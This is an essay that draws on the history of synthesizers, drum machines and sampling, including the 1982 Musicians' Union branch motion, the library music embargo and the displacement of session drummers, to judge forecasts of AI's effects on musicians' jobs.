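# Synthesizers, drum machines and sampling as a guide to AI's effects on work

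## How past music machines are used to forecast AI's effects on jobs

Synthesizers, drum machines and samplers are electronic instruments that spread through popular music between the late 1960s and the 1990s. Each could supply a part that a producer would otherwise have hired someone to play, and many musicians expected to lose work to them. People now often cite that episode when they argue about artificial intelligence and jobs. The usual argument is that some British musicians wanted to ban synthesizers in 1982, yet musicians still exist, so present fears about AI are overdone. The proposed ban was a branch motion that never became union policy, as Mixdown's *The UK Musicians Union tried to ban synths 40 years ago today* (2022) points out. Others respond that many players did lose their living, and that it was little comfort to them that music carried on.

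### The machines and the players

A synthesizer generates sound electronically by modulating simple waveforms, such as sine and triangle waves, and can imitate other instruments or make new sounds. *Applications and Advances of Artificial Intelligence in Music Generation* (2024) says synthesizers became popular in the 1970s, with Moog and Roland as the iconic brands. A drum machine plays programmed rhythms using synthesized or recorded drum sounds. A sampler records a sound and plays it back at different pitches and times, so a producer can play recorded violin notes from a keyboard or build a new track from pieces of an old record. These machines also changed what people wanted to hear. *Music and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) credits the Roland TR-909 drum machine with influencing techno, house and acid house, and the Akai MPC sampler with a major influence on hip hop.

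In 1983 manufacturers settled on MIDI (Musical Instrument Digital Interface), a standard that let electronic instruments control one another. A MIDI cable carries no sound, only instructions such as which note to start, how hard to strike it and when to stop. This let one person at a keyboard or computer run a roomful of instruments and correct a wrong note without asking anyone to play the part again.

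The workers most exposed to these machines were session musicians, whom producers hire by the session to play on other people's recordings. Producers prized session drummers for their consistency, according to Aeon's *What drum machines can teach us about artificial intelligence*, and drum machines offer that same consistency.

Two unions recur in this history. The American Federation of Musicians, founded in 1896, represents players in the United States and Canada. Its city and regional branches, called Locals, include Local 47 in Los Angeles and Local 802 in New York. It negotiates minimum pay for recording, film and theatre work. In the spring of 2026 it was bargaining with Sony, Universal, Warner and Hollywood Records. Elsila's *Musicians Take On A.I.* (2026) lists consent and compensation among the union's demands. The Musicians' Union, founded in 1893, is its British counterpart.

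### What people infer from the comparison

In an interview covered in August 2026 by MusicRadar's *Dr Dre has words for those who oppose the use of AI*, the hip-hop producer Dr. Dre said that opponents of AI sound like people who would have opposed the drum machine or synthesizers. He regards AI as a new tool and thinks only those who have trouble creating feel threatened by it. Mikey Shulman is the chief executive of Suno, which sells a generative music system (an AI model that produces finished music, often with vocals and lyrics, from a short description). In MusicRadar's *We're the Ozempic of the music industry*, he similarly says that technology pushes music forward and new genres get invented. He may well be right about genres, but a genre can flourish while the people who used to play on records go without work. It also matters that Dre is a producer, because producers do the hiring.

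In MusicRadar's *No one noticed that half the playlist was AI-created* (2025), Adam Douglas says that synthesizers replaced neither violinists nor guitarists. He says they created work for programmers and for the people who build the machines, and that orchestras earned extra money recording the samples that were supposed to put them out of work. He gives no figures. The article also reports a forecast by Sonarworks, an audio software company, that producers and composers will benefit most from AI, while session musicians and studio engineers are particularly at risk.

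Letzing (2026) makes a broader version of the argument in *Technology will take our jobs?*, written for the World Economic Forum. He notes that people still pay to hear other people play more than a century after the player piano was invented, and that the number of employed musicians in the European Union rose by nearly 30 percent between 2021 and 2023. Bank tellers and radiologists have survived too, and he infers that professions are more resilient than forecasters suppose, though he adds that not every worker will keep their job. The European figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the pandemic was still keeping many venues shut in 2021 and some of the rise must be musicians going back to work. Leogrande, a drummer, applies the comparison outside music in *Count Me In*, an essay on the information security job market, which uses the drum machines of the early 1980s to argue that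 a machine replaces only the mechanical part of the work.

Others emphasize the jobs musicians lost. Pawlo, a woodwind player, spent years as a recording representative at Local 802. In *The only thing constant is change* (2024), he recalls a survey by the Local that found 40 percent fewer players on recording contracts for 1983 to 1984, and he argues that sampled sounds, music libraries and other technology have eliminated thousands of jobs. The contract count alone cannot show whether the machines or a bad year in the recording business caused the fall. Hicks, an interviewee in *Encrypted Careers* (2023), says technology has been replacing live studio musicians for decades, mainly because it costs less.

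In *If AI Starts Making Music on Its Own, What Happens to Musicians?*, a 2023 podcast, the composer Shelly Palmer tells Parshall that he brought a synthesizer to a recording session around 1970 and played six lines of string parts. The union's steward made the producer pay Palmer for every musician he had replaced. Producers soon refused to keep paying this way. Palmer estimates that they went from hiring 600 musicians to hiring perhaps 50 a year, the same ones over and over, and he expects AI to repeat the pattern. His figures are rough and recalled from half a century earlier. He also thinks AI will make the best composer-producers ten times more productive.

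Poleg's essay *Who Will Get Canned in 2026?*, from the last days of 2025, goes back further, to the musicians who accompanied silent films. About 24,000 of them worked in theatres in the United States and Canada in 1927, and about 7,200 had lost their jobs by 1930. Poleg argues that recorded sound did not have to match a live band because it was cheap and audiences accepted it. He infers that human labor in many fields will become a premium option, as live music is now. Carrie Marshall, in TechRadar's *I'm old enough to remember when musicians wanted to ban synths* (2026), describes the 1982 comparison but rejects it, arguing that earlier machines helped musicians make music, whereas AI-generated songs compete with theirs for playlist space and royalties.

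In *I Never Said That*, bethonai1 quotes and concedes a reader's objection that people who were wrong about the electric guitar may still be right about AI, since a false alarm in the past proves nothing about the next one. Strictly speaking, that is true, but a record of past alarms can still be evidence if somebody collects it properly, and there is an established way to do that.

### Forecasting from a reference class

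The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky set out the method in *Intuitive Prediction* (1979). They had noticed that people who forecast a particular case, such as the sales of a new book, reason from its details and neglect how similar cases turned out. The remedy, which Kahneman later named the outside view, is to start the forecast from the outcomes of similar past cases and then look at the details of the new one. The past cases judged similar enough to use are called the reference class.

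In practice the forecaster goes through four steps:

1. Choose the class, before knowing which answer it will give.
2. Collect the outcomes of all its members, including the dull ones and the failures, so as to see their spread as well as their average.
3. Place the new case in that spread. With no further information, it belongs near the middle.
4. Adjust for ways in which the new case differs, and only as far as there is evidence that such differences have mattered before.

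Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of planning, turned this into a practical tool for large construction projects, whose promoters habitually underestimate the cost. An early use was in 2004, for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh with a base estimate of £255 million from its promoters. The estimate was adjusted using the record of comparable rail projects, which required no judgment about Edinburgh's streets. Half of those projects had overrun their estimates by no more than 40 percent, and four fifths by no more than 57 percent. So a budget with an even chance of being enough was £255 million × 1.40, or £357 million, and one with a four-in-five chance was £255 million × 1.57, or about £400 million.

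Most of the public statements about music stop after the first step, choosing a class. Dre picks the drum machine and assumes everyone knows how it turned out. Palmer does the same with the synthesizer and gets the opposite outcome. Flyvbjerg also had many projects and a single outcome, cost, which accountants had measured in much the same way each time. Writers on music technology have only a handful of machines to compare, and they seldom agree on what they are counting.

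### One event, many classes

Choosing the class is harder than it sounds. In the nineteenth century, the logician John Venn illustrated the difficulty with an imaginary Englishman who has consumption and is wondering whether to move to Madeira. Suppose that living there harms nine in ten Englishmen but helps nine in ten consumptives. Both statistics can be true and he belongs to both groups, but the first is a reason to stay in England and the second is a reason to move. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any event belongs to indefinitely many classes, which give different forecasts, and the statistics alone do not settle which class to use.

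Forecasts for generative music depend on which earlier machine it is compared with, and that choice depends on how the AI is described. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026), a book about AI in the creative industries, describes AI as an assistive instrument that amplifies human creativity. That description groups it with the synthesizer and the electric guitar, which musicians adopted and found uses for. If a generative system is instead a cheap substitute for hiring performers, the precedent is the film soundtrack, which replaced the cinema musicians Poleg discusses. Scientific American's *AI music is booming, and the player piano saw it coming* argues that the player piano is the closest parallel, since it too promised polished music to people with no training. The player piano put neither concert pianists nor music teachers out of work, and it created some new jobs in recording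 and punching the paper rolls. Yet Christopher White, a music theorist interviewed in the article, thinks most of the jobs writing advertising jingles and podcast themes will probably disappear.

Some forecasts compare AI with machines from outside music. Duke University's *When the Studio Lets the Algorithm In* notes that the camera pushed painters toward new styles, but it doubts the parallel with AI, arguing that the threat to artists' livelihoods is now far greater than the one nineteenth-century portraitists faced. For the economy as a whole, Knowable Magazine compares AI with mechanical looms and automobiles, which optimists can cite as sources of whole new industries.

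A useful reference class for AI contains machines that employers adopted, not every machine that musicians feared. Mix's *Back to the Future of AI Music* (2025) discusses the Novachord, in effect a synthesizer built from vacuum tubes. In 1939 *DownBeat* ran a headline asking whether new instruments kill jobs, and reported that the American Federation of Musicians had forbidden its members to play the Novachord in orchestras. The feared job losses never came, because the makers built only about a thousand. A class with many such machines would suggest that fears about music machines rarely come true. But a machine that hardly anybody bought is very weak evidence about one that is widely used, and Scientific American reports that Suno had two million paying subscribers by February 2026.

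Choosing which past cases to compare with AI takes judgment, and so does adjusting the forecast for how AI differs from them. When Sound On Sound and Sonarworks surveyed musicians about AI, many respondents thought jazz and blues would be the least susceptible, since those styles are hard to turn into MIDI. The magazine's writer was less sure, because AI does not reduce music to a simplified code as MIDI does.

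The best way to choose which past machines to compare with AI is probably by how they changed the demand for players. They are informative about session work to the extent that AI changes that demand in the same way. Economists have a fairly simple way of describing such changes.

### How a machine cuts work and how it adds work

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo distinguish several ways automation can raise or lower demand for workers. The displacement effect is the fall in demand when a machine takes over tasks workers did. The productivity effect is the rise in demand when cheaper production leads people to buy more of the product. Machines also create new tasks, such as programming drum patterns.

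In *Anticipatory Music Transformer*, Thickstun, Hall and colleagues (2023) introduce a model that writes accompaniments, and in an appendix on ethics they apply the first two effects to composers. They say they do not know which effect will be stronger. If there is large unmet demand for new music, cheaper production could mean more work for composers. They also warn against the belief, common among engineers, that tools which assist people do not harm employment, since a tool that makes one worker highly productive can replace a team.

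Suppose that a city's studios run 100 sessions a year with ten players each, which makes 1,000 paid places. If a machine reduces the number of players needed to two per session, the productivity effect would have to raise the number of sessions to 500 a year to keep the same number of paid places.

| Case | Sessions | Paid places per session | Total paid places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
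| Machine, no growth in sessions | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Machine, sessions double | 200 | 2 | 400 |
| Machine, sessions double, each also hires a programmer | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| Machine, sessions grow fivefold | 500 | 2 | 1,000 |

Sessions must increase fivefold for the players' paid work to hold steady. Even if sessions doubled, which would be a boom in most industries, the players would have 60 percent less work. New tasks offset some of the loss, but the 200 places for programmers in the fourth row go to people who can program, and they may not be the violinists who lost work.

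Whether buyers would order five times as many sessions depends largely on how far the price drops. If players' fees are half the cost of a session, and the studio, engineer and other expenses are the other half, cutting ten players to two lowers the cost from 100 to 60. Buyers would have to respond to a 40 percent discount by ordering five times as much, which would triple their total spending on recording. That can happen when a product has been far too expensive for most of the people who want it, but it is unlikely in a business that already serves most of its potential customers.

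### Three outcomes to forecast

Even with the right class and a good account of the mechanism, there are at least three ways to judge what happened to musicians, and they can lead to different conclusions. One can look at the number of people in the occupation, the amount of paid work in one segment of it, or who gets that work. A segment is a part of an occupation with its own employers and pay, such as session drumming or theatre playing.

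An occupation can keep its size while one segment collapses, because each segment is a small share of the total. In a hypothetical country with 100,000 musicians, 3,000 make their living from session work. If session work falls by 80 percent and 2,400 of them leave music for good, the national count drops by only 2.4 percent. If the other 97,000 jobs, in teaching, churches, weddings and touring, grow by 3 percent over the same period, the total ends up slightly higher. In reality the count would change even less, because some players who lost studio work would give lessons instead and still be counted as musicians in the census, at perhaps half their old income.

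Much of the disagreement over the music comparison comes from people measuring different things. Letzing cites a headcount and Pawlo cites paid work in one segment in one city, so both can be right. Palmer's recollection also bears on how work was distributed, because the fifty or so musicians whom producers kept calling were presumably busier than before.

A new technology can divide a union when some members gain from it and others lose. *When Hollywood Union Members Embraced Artificial Music*, from Pessimists Archive, recounts how some Hollywood members of the American Federation of Musicians welcomed recorded music in cinemas while the union campaigned against it. An advertisement from that period, which Poleg reproduces, complained that 300 musicians in Hollywood were supplying the music for thousands of theatres. This gave the 300 steady work but was a disaster for a pianist in a Cincinnati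 cinema.

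## Synthesizers and the British Musicians' Union

In January 1982, Barry Manilow toured Britain with synthesizer players who imitated the sound of the orchestra from his previous tour. This set off a dispute over synthesizers in the British Musicians' Union. On 23 May, the union's Central London Branch passed a motion to ban synthesizers, drum machines and any electronic device "capable of recreating the sounds of conventional musical instruments". The writer Dylan Jones, quoted in MusicRadar's *The union passed a motion to ban the use of synths*, says members worried especially about West End theatres, where they imagined technicians filling the orchestra pits.

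Taken literally, the motion covered far more than Manilow's tour, because it defined the machines by what they could do, regardless of what players used them for. A pop group that only wanted strange new noises would have broken the rule, as would an arranger who wanted to avoid paying violinists. Many synthesizer players belonged to the union, and some briefly formed their own organization, the Union of Sound Synthesists. According to Mixdown, some music journalists began calling the branch "MU loonies".

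### Was there ever a ban?

The 1982 vote on synthesizers took place in a single branch of the Musicians' Union. According to *Under suspicion* (Roy, 2023), a study based on the union's archive, the union had about 130 branches in the mid-1970s, and a national Executive Committee of 20 elected members decided policy. In the popular version, the whole union banned the synthesizer. Four Four's *On this day in 1982 the music industry tried to ban synthesisers* (2026) describes "delegates" voting for the measures, which sounds like a national conference.

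That committee passed its own resolution on synthesizers in November 1982, and the accounts conflict from this point on. Mixdown says the resolution was much more nuanced than the branch's motion and that a ban was never official policy, but ends by saying that the union lifted "their ban" in the late 1990s. MusicRadar, citing a website on the union's history, says a ban was never policy, but says in the same sentence that the committee resolved to ban synthesizers. It then says the ban continued until 1997, with hardly any enforcement. Neither article quotes the resolution.

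The accounts of the union's historians, John Williamson and Martin Cloonan, make a national ban look unlikely. In *Music lessons for the movement?*, published in Scottish Left Review, they write that people have often wrongly accused the union of trying to ban the latest invention, when it generally tried to get work out of new technology or to limit the damage. *Players' work time* (2016), their history of the union, describes it as at least as opportunist as it was oppositional. These judgments cover more than a century of union policy, so they do not settle what the committee wrote in one particular November.

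An interview from three years later is more direct evidence. In One Two Testing's *Overtones* (1985), a feature in a British magazine for players, the union's General Secretary, John Morton, said that tours like Manilow's brought in a flood of complaints from musicians who had lost work, but that these complaints did not amount to a policy on synthesizers. He added that the union's session members included synthesizer players and operators of the LinnDrum, a drum machine. Morton had an obvious interest in making the union look modern, but he would have been unlikely to say this to a magazine read by synthesizer players if his union had a ban on synthesizers in force.

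The story that the union lifted a synthesizer ban in 1997 is probably wrong. MusicRadar gives that year for the union's decision to admit DJs, which Williamson and Cloonan also place in the 1990s. A later writer could easily have confused the new membership rule with the end of a ban. Tribune's *You Shouldn’t have to Do It Yourself* (2019) dates the union's change of attitude toward synthesizers and multitrack recording to the 1980s. If that is right, there was no ban left to lift by 1997. On the available evidence, one branch voted for a ban and the national union did not adopt it.

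### What the union wanted instead

Morton himself was concerned with how many people a job should employ. He imagined Frank Sinatra booking the Albert Hall with three synthesizers. The union would say, he told One Two Testing, that "that job's worth 10 people, 10 people ought to be working on it". He considered anything pop groups did with synthesizers legitimate, and he had never heard anyone object to a musician making a string quartet on a Fairlight, an expensive computer instrument of the period. But an arranger who hired two string players to back a singer and used a synthesizer for the rest, to avoid paying a full section, could expect trouble. The union thus distinguished between people making their own records and people producing music for others, although apparently nobody had written the distinction down.

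Unlike a ban, a staffing rule like this lets employers use synthesizers but removes the savings. If a promoter has to pay ten musicians either way, a synthesizer saves nothing on fees, and the only reason left to use one is its sound. The American Federation of Musicians had tried the same idea in 1939. According to an article in Literary Hub, within weeks of the union's ban on the Novachord, the manufacturer had negotiated a compromise. Members could play the Novachord professionally as long as it did not replace another instrument and the job had not previously called for several instruments. The steward who made a producer pay Shelly Palmer for every player Palmer had replaced was following similar logic. Such rules last only while the union can enforce them, and by Palmer's account producers soon refused.

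Morton was also willing to settle for less than full staffing. The skater Robin Cousins planned to tour an ice show with taped music, and the union insisted on a live orchestra. Cousins refused and the show did not go ahead. Morton said afterwards that the union would probably have accepted a tape made specially for the show, plus a band at the beginning, end or interval, "to get a bit of work for some musicians". This suggests that the union did not seriously expect to stop the technology.

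### The Mellotron and the library embargo

The union had objected to substitutes for players before. According to MusicRadar, the union tried to stop the use of the Mellotron in the 1960s because the instrument could play string parts. Each key plays a tape recording of a musician playing one note, so the Mellotron was a forerunner of the sampler. The objection evidently had little effect, since the Beatles opened "Strawberry Fields Forever" with Mellotron flutes in 1967.

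The union did impose a ban in a much longer dispute over library music, which is stock music that publishers record in advance and license to television, radio and film producers. The union objected that nobody could control how often a producer used a recording. A three-hour session with an orchestra might supply a program's theme tune for years, when the broadcaster would otherwise have hired musicians again. Roy found that the union's Executive Committee ended its agreements with library publishers in November 1962 and announced a total embargo in the autumn of 1965. Members who broke the embargo risked a fine, suspension or permanent expulsion.

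The publishers took their recording sessions to Germany, Belgium, Holland and Switzerland. In 1965 the *Daily Mail* reported that German musicians in Stuttgart had recorded the music introducing the BBC's television news. Publishers went abroad both because of the embargo and because continental orchestras were cheaper. The managing director of the publisher Boosey & Hawkes complained that British fees were so high that no ordinary recording could justify them.

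Other sessions took place secretly in London, some in the basement studio of the publisher KPM. The musicians there dreaded a visit from Don Smith, the union's sessions organizer, whom they called "Dr. Death". When he turned up, somebody would improvise an excuse. The union had few informants, and they were not always right. In October 1968 a string player reported a suspicious session at which he had recorded short, untitled pieces labeled A to K. The union investigated and found that about 28 musicians had been recording the soundtrack of a science-fiction comedy, *Zeta One*, which the rules allowed.

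The strongest opposition to the embargo came from London members, who were losing the sessions. They asked the Executive Committee to consider whether making library music would create more sessions than it destroyed, or in economists' terms, whether the productivity effect was larger than the displacement effect. Roy doesn't mention anyone working out an answer. In January 1976 the Central London Branch called on the union to offer every publisher the terms it had already given to ATV, a commercial television company, and a motion to change the policy won by 85 votes to one.

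In the 1970s this branch wanted the union to lift its ban on library recordings. Six years later, in 1982, it voted for a ban on synthesizers. Both positions protected paid work, since library recordings brought sessions to London players and synthesizers threatened to take them away.

The embargo ended on 1 July 1978, when the union signed an agreement with KPM and two other library publishers. By the autumn ten companies had signed, each for a trial year. Each player would receive £35 for a three-hour session, in which the producer could record up to 20 minutes of music. At that rate an orchestra the size of the one on *Zeta One* would have cost £980 in basic fees. Roy points out that by 1978 composers with home studios and synthesizers were beginning to displace orchestral library music, and the agreement came too late for many members.

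For thirteen years the embargo moved much of the work from musicians in London to musicians in Cologne and Brussels, but producers kept using library music. A ban on synthesizers would have been even harder to enforce, because a composer with a synthesizer could work alone at home, while a library publisher had to find an orchestra and a studio. Williamson and Cloonan note that the union has always had trouble monitoring music's scattered workplaces, and that its freelance members can seldom strike.

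### How an imitator became an instrument

An analog synthesizer imitates an instrument in stages. An oscillator makes a steady tone, a filter removes some of the higher frequencies, and an envelope sets how each note begins and dies away. To imitate a trumpet, the player sets the filter to open quickly as the note starts, because a brass note gets brighter as it gets louder. For strings, the player makes the volume rise more slowly. The result resembles the real instrument, but each note tends to begin the same way. In a real string section, twenty violinists never play exactly together or exactly in tune, and much of the section's richness comes from those small differences.

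The Moog synthesizers of the late 1960s cost almost $15,000, Literary Hub reports, and could play only one note at a time. To replace a string section, somebody had to record each line separately and layer them on tape, as Palmer did with his six string parts. This worked in a studio but not on stage. By the early 1980s musicians could buy synthesizers that played whole chords, so a few keyboard players could stand in for an orchestra at a concert. This is probably why the British dispute arose then and began with a concert tour.

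Many buyers had no interest in imitating other instruments. George Harrison ordered a Moog after Bernie Krause, who sold them, demonstrated one for him in Los Angeles in 1968. It came without a manual, and Harrison could not do much with it. One side of his 1969 album *Electronic Sound* was a recording of Krause's demonstration, full of growls, hisses and warbles that sounded nothing like an orchestra. Thirty years earlier, the Novachord had not been very convincing as a trumpet, so musicians used it for sounds that only it could make, such as the ghostly accompaniment to Vera Lynn's "We'll Meet Again" and parts of Franz Waxman's score for *Rebecca*.

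Historians and sociologists have mostly studied how people came to accept such machines as instruments. In *Analog Days* (2002), Trevor Pinch and Frank Trocco describe two inventors who disagreed about what a synthesizer was for. Robert Moog gave his a keyboard, which any pianist could use. Don Buchla avoided one because he thought it would lead players back to familiar music. Keyboards became standard, which made it much easier to substitute synthesizers for other instruments, since a producer could give a violin part to a pianist. Paul Théberge's *Any Sound You Can Imagine* (1997) covers the digital instruments of the 1980s, which came with ready-made sounds. He argues that musicians became consumers of technology as much as players of it.

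Michaud (2019), in *After the Music Box*, finds the same pattern over a century of automated music. Audiences distrust a machine at first, and its meaning settles only after people have found uses for it. She describes a 1926 concert in Donaueschingen, Germany, where the audience hesitated after a mechanical piano with nobody at the keyboard finished a piece. A reviewer wondered whether one should applaud. Pinch and Bijsterveld (2003), in *Should one applaud?*, treat the arrival of new music technology as a breach of convention, when people argue over what separates an instrument from a mere machine.

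Musicians were still arguing about synthesizers in 1983, at a two-day seminar in New York covered in The Christian Science Monitor's *Synthesizers*. Serious synthesizer players there resented the suggestion that they were technicians. Jones uses the same word for the intruders whom London members imagined in the theatre pits. Supporters held that the synthesizer was an instrument in its own right and would never replace a legitimate one. The reporter, an acoustic pianist, enjoyed the event but observed that synthesizers were increasingly replacing other instruments in commercial music. The reporter asked why anyone would hire six horn players and a drummer when one synthesizer and a drum machine would do.

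Both sides had a point. When a group wrote songs around electronic sounds, no violinist lost a booking, because the group would not have hired one. Some work also survived because clients cared about the difference, and Morton told One Two Testing that the union relied on people who insisted on the real sound of strings. Where strings only filled out the background, a cheap approximation was good enough. In a 1983 debate that MusicRadar's *It's cheating if you like for somebody who can't play an instrument* revisits, the futurist Ray Hammond feared for musicians who did formulaic work. The singer Peter Gabriel was far more enthusiastic about the machine, but he and Hammond agreed that great players would always be able to do things a computer could not, which offered little protection to competent players who made a living from advertising jingles.

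The synthesizer's success with its own sounds may even have made it easier to replace orchestral players. Once listeners were used to electronic textures on hit records, a producer had less reason to worry that they would miss the orchestra, and might stop considering strings at all. String players lose work through such a change in taste just as surely as through a good imitation, but the loss is much harder to trace because no one can identify the players who would have been hired.

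### What became of the jobs

The work at stake in 1982 was mostly accompaniment: playing for singers on tour, recording string and brass parts, and playing in theatre orchestras. Figures for how much of it disappeared are scarce, and neither Mixdown nor MusicRadar gives the number of players Manilow did without.

The union's membership, one of the few numbers available, stayed at around 38,000 in the early 1980s, according to One Two Testing. But Morton said in the same interview that the union never checked whether its members were earning money from playing. A session violinist who had lost half her bookings would still count as one member, as would the keyboard player who had replaced her colleagues. The steady total does make a general collapse in work unlikely, because membership fell from about 20,000 to under 7,000 when sound film arrived. However, a large loss of work in one segment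 could easily have left the total unchanged.

Freelance work makes such losses hard to see in statistics. A 2012 report for the union, cited by Williamson and Cloonan, found that 94 percent of musicians worked freelance for all or part of their income. When a producer buys a synthesizer, a freelance trombonist gets fewer calls and may never learn why, and nobody announces redundancies as they would if a factory closed. Most of the union's members also earned little from recordings, so studio work could shrink a great deal with little effect on the average musician's income.

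The remaining evidence is testimony, and most of it supports the branch's fear that synthesizers would take some orchestral work. The 1983 report from New York describes substitution as already happening, and Roy finds it in library music. Thirty years later, the film composers Carl Davis and Christopher Gunning complained in the *Guardian* about synthesized orchestras on soundtracks. MusicRadar, which thinks the motion ridiculous, concedes that technology has replaced real musicians in certain areas of the business but argues that the business as a whole has grown. As a precedent for AI, the synthesizer therefore shows the direction of the change in one segment, but the testimony doesn't establish whether orchestral players lost a tenth of their accompanying work or most of it.

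The failure of the ban doesn't show how large the effect on jobs was either. The motion combined a prediction, that synthesizers would take players' jobs, with a remedy. The union never applied the remedy, which might well have failed for unrelated reasons. The library embargo failed despite being a total ban backed by penalties, although the union was right that broadcasters would use cheap recordings in place of musicians, and its own records show the BBC doing so more and more. Showing that the fear about synthesizers was wrong would take evidence that tours, studios and theatres went on hiring as many orchestral players as before.

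## Drum machines and session drummers

Drum machines threatened fewer people than synthesizers did, but those people are easier to identify. Most recordings need only one drummer, so a producer who programmed the drums usually did so instead of calling a specific drummer. Several of those drummers later described what happened to their work.

### From rhythm boxes to recorded drums

The first commercial drum machine was the Wurlitzer SideMan of 1959, a large cabinet in which a motor turned a wheel lined with electrical contacts, each of which triggered a percussion sound. The SideMan and its successors played preset dance rhythms such as the samba, mainly for people who played the organ alone. In 1967 the British Musicians' Union warned that such "robot drummers" threatened human ones, according to *Beatbox* (Smith, 2024), a dissertation on the programmable drum machine. The machines filled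 in for drummers in some small live jobs. Don Lewis, an organist and engineer, told Dalla Riva (*Stick To The Beat*, 2025) that he used his organ's built-in rhythms at a Denver bar because it had no room for a percussionist.

In 1978 the Japanese manufacturer Roland put a microprocessor in a drum machine, the CR-78, so owners could write and store their own rhythms. In its advertisement, Roland showed two bored musicians waiting for Louie, their habitually late drummer, and conceded that such machines "may not replace the drummers of the world". Solida (2014), in *Synth icons*, compares the CR-78 to clockwork crickets and thinks it posed little threat to session players.

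Roland's TR-808 followed in 1980. It makes its sounds from electronic tones and noise, and the user programs it with a step sequencer, a row of sixteen buttons that divide a bar into equal parts. In a plain rock beat, the bass drum goes on steps 1 and 9, the snare on 5 and 13, and the hi-hat (a pair of small cymbals) on every odd step. At 120 beats per minute each step lasts an eighth of a second, and the machine repeats the bar without drifting. But the 808 didn't sound much like a drum kit, and MusicRadar's *Much like its predecessor, the 909 was also a commercial flop* (2025) describes its sales as a failure. Roland stopped making it in 1983. Secondhand prices then fell, often below $100, and hip-hop and dance producers bought it for the odd sounds that had put professionals off.

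Roger Linn, who had worked as a session guitarist, built a more realistic drum machine. His LM-1, also from 1980, played digital recordings of real drums. It had twelve sounds but no crash or ride cymbals, because Linn could not afford the memory, according to the National Music Centre's *Linn LM-1 Drum Computer*. The machine stored each second of sound as 28,000 one-byte measurements, so a 0.3-second snare hit took up about 8 kilobytes, while a three-second cymbal sound would have needed 84. Some of the drums could play at two volumes, loud and soft, with nothing in between.

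The LM-1 also corrected its user's timing. If someone tapped a note 20 milliseconds late, the machine could move it to the nearest step. A shuffle control delayed every second step. At 120 beats per minute, a delay of about 42 milliseconds makes the first note of each pair twice as long as the second, as in a blues shuffle. A keyboard player with poor rhythm could therefore produce a steady, swinging drum part. In 1982 Linn replaced the LM-1 with the cheaper LinnDrum, which added the cymbals the LM-1 lacked. It outsold the LM-1 and its own successor combined, according to the National Music Centre's *Linn LinnDrum*.

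| Machine | Price when new | Units sold | Drummers' work it could do | Work it left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preset boxes, from 1959 | various | various | Simple accompaniment for a solo player | Nearly all recording |
| Roland TR-808, 1980 | $1,195 | about 12,000 | Whole programmed parts, in electronic sounds | Anything that needed realistic drums |
| Linn LM-1, 1980 | $4,995 | about 500 | Realistic bass drum, snare and toms in strict time | Crash and ride cymbals, fine shades of loudness, reacting to other players |
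| LinnDrum, 1982 | about $3,000 | about 5,000 | The same, with cymbals | Fine shades of loudness, reacting to other players |

Only five hundred LM-1s were sold, about half as many as the harmless Novachord, but sales figures are a poor guide to displacement. Who bought the machines matters more, and Mix reports that the buyers all seem to have been producers and composers who had previously hired session players. One machine could also play on any number of records. A studio that used its LM-1 on a hundred records paid about $50 per record and saved the hours that engineers spend placing microphones around a drum kit. A reader's letter in Garsed and Dean's *The beat goes on* says machines were cheaper because drums were difficult to record.

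### What drummers still played

Some producers programmed the main beat and hired a person for the rest. Before he had a hit of his own, Paul Hardcastle was building a reputation as a session hi-hat player. He told Muzines that the producer Steve Levine used him alongside a Linn track because a real hi-hat gave it more bounce. Stereo Society describes a working day in which the New York session drummer Allan Schwartzberg went to the Power Station studio to add to a Grace Jones recording that already had a drum machine on it.

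Reacting to other musicians was the hardest part of a session drummer's work to automate. *drum machines vs real drums* (2011) is a session drummer's account of working on Nik Kershaw's first album, *Human Racing*. The producer had almost finished it with an Oberheim DMX, a rival to the Linn machines, but the result felt "stodgy", so he hired the drummer to play over the top. The engineer then measured the timing to find out why the result had improved. Kershaw's guitar tended to push slightly ahead of the machine going into a chorus. Without realizing it, the drummer had pushed ahead too, and had fallen back in the next verse. A machine that follows only its own clock cannot make these adjustments, which were a matter of milliseconds.

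Drum machines often replaced only part of a session drummer's work. Playing a hi-hat over a finished track is still paid work, though it presumably takes less time than recording a whole album.

### The click track

Studios wanted drummers to play like machines before they could buy good drum machines. Musicians used to follow the drummer's tempo, but with a click track, everyone plays along to a metronome in their headphones. Jack Stilgoe, a drummer who studies technology policy, argues in his Aeon essay that producers adopted the click because they wanted more control. He writes that human drummers were becoming more robotic while the machines were becoming more human. Studios also began to record the parts of a drum kit separately, a division of labor he calls "musical Fordism".

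Jimmy Bralower, a New York session drummer in those years, dates the change to disco in an interview with Amendola, *Jimmy Bralower*. "Before then I was the metronome," he says. Engineers who now had 24 tracks of tape wanted each drum isolated on its own track. They taped up the drums and sometimes kept a drummer hitting them for eight hours to get a sound, while watching a meter to check that every stroke was equally loud. Bralower found this a nightmare, and says the drum machine gave him back some control. The disco producer Giorgio Moroder told Linn that he used to record a drummer playing one simple beat for about 20 minutes so he could write songs to it. A drum machine was an obvious substitute for that kind of booking.

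Drummers were so exposed to replacement by drum machines partly because producers had already reduced much of the job to even strokes at a fixed tempo, the part of drumming a simple computer does best.

Dalla Riva tries to measure the change with data from Spotify, which estimates each song's tempo and gives the estimate a confidence score. On playlists of songs from each decade, the average score rises from 30 percent for the 1950s to 70 percent for the 1980s. He credits part of the rise to human drummers who were trying to match the machines. The measure is rough, because a song with a shapeless introduction also scores low and many of the 1980s songs used drum machines. One of his examples is Rick Allen of Def Leppard, whose playing became stricter during the decade. But Allen lost an arm in a car crash at the end of 1984 and went on to play a partly electronic kit, so his case is weak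 evidence about drummers in general.

### Four drummers

In 2003 the Los Angeles Times' *Beat at their own game* reported what had happened to several of the best-known session drummers of the previous forty years. Hal Blaine had played on "Good Vibrations", "Mrs. Robinson" and dozens of other number-one records. He was in constant demand in the 1960s and early 1970s, but the calls stopped in the following decade. By 2003 he was 74, had sold about 150 of his gold records and said he would be homeless without his pension.

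Blaine blamed "those machines", and they probably did end any hope of a recovery. But according to the newspaper, musical fashion had also moved away from him, and he was about 51 when the LM-1 came out. He had lost his house and yacht in a bitter divorce. Blaine's own generation had displaced an older one without any new machine. Veteran players complained that the young rock musicians were "wrecking the business", and the group that included Blaine became known as the Wrecking Crew.

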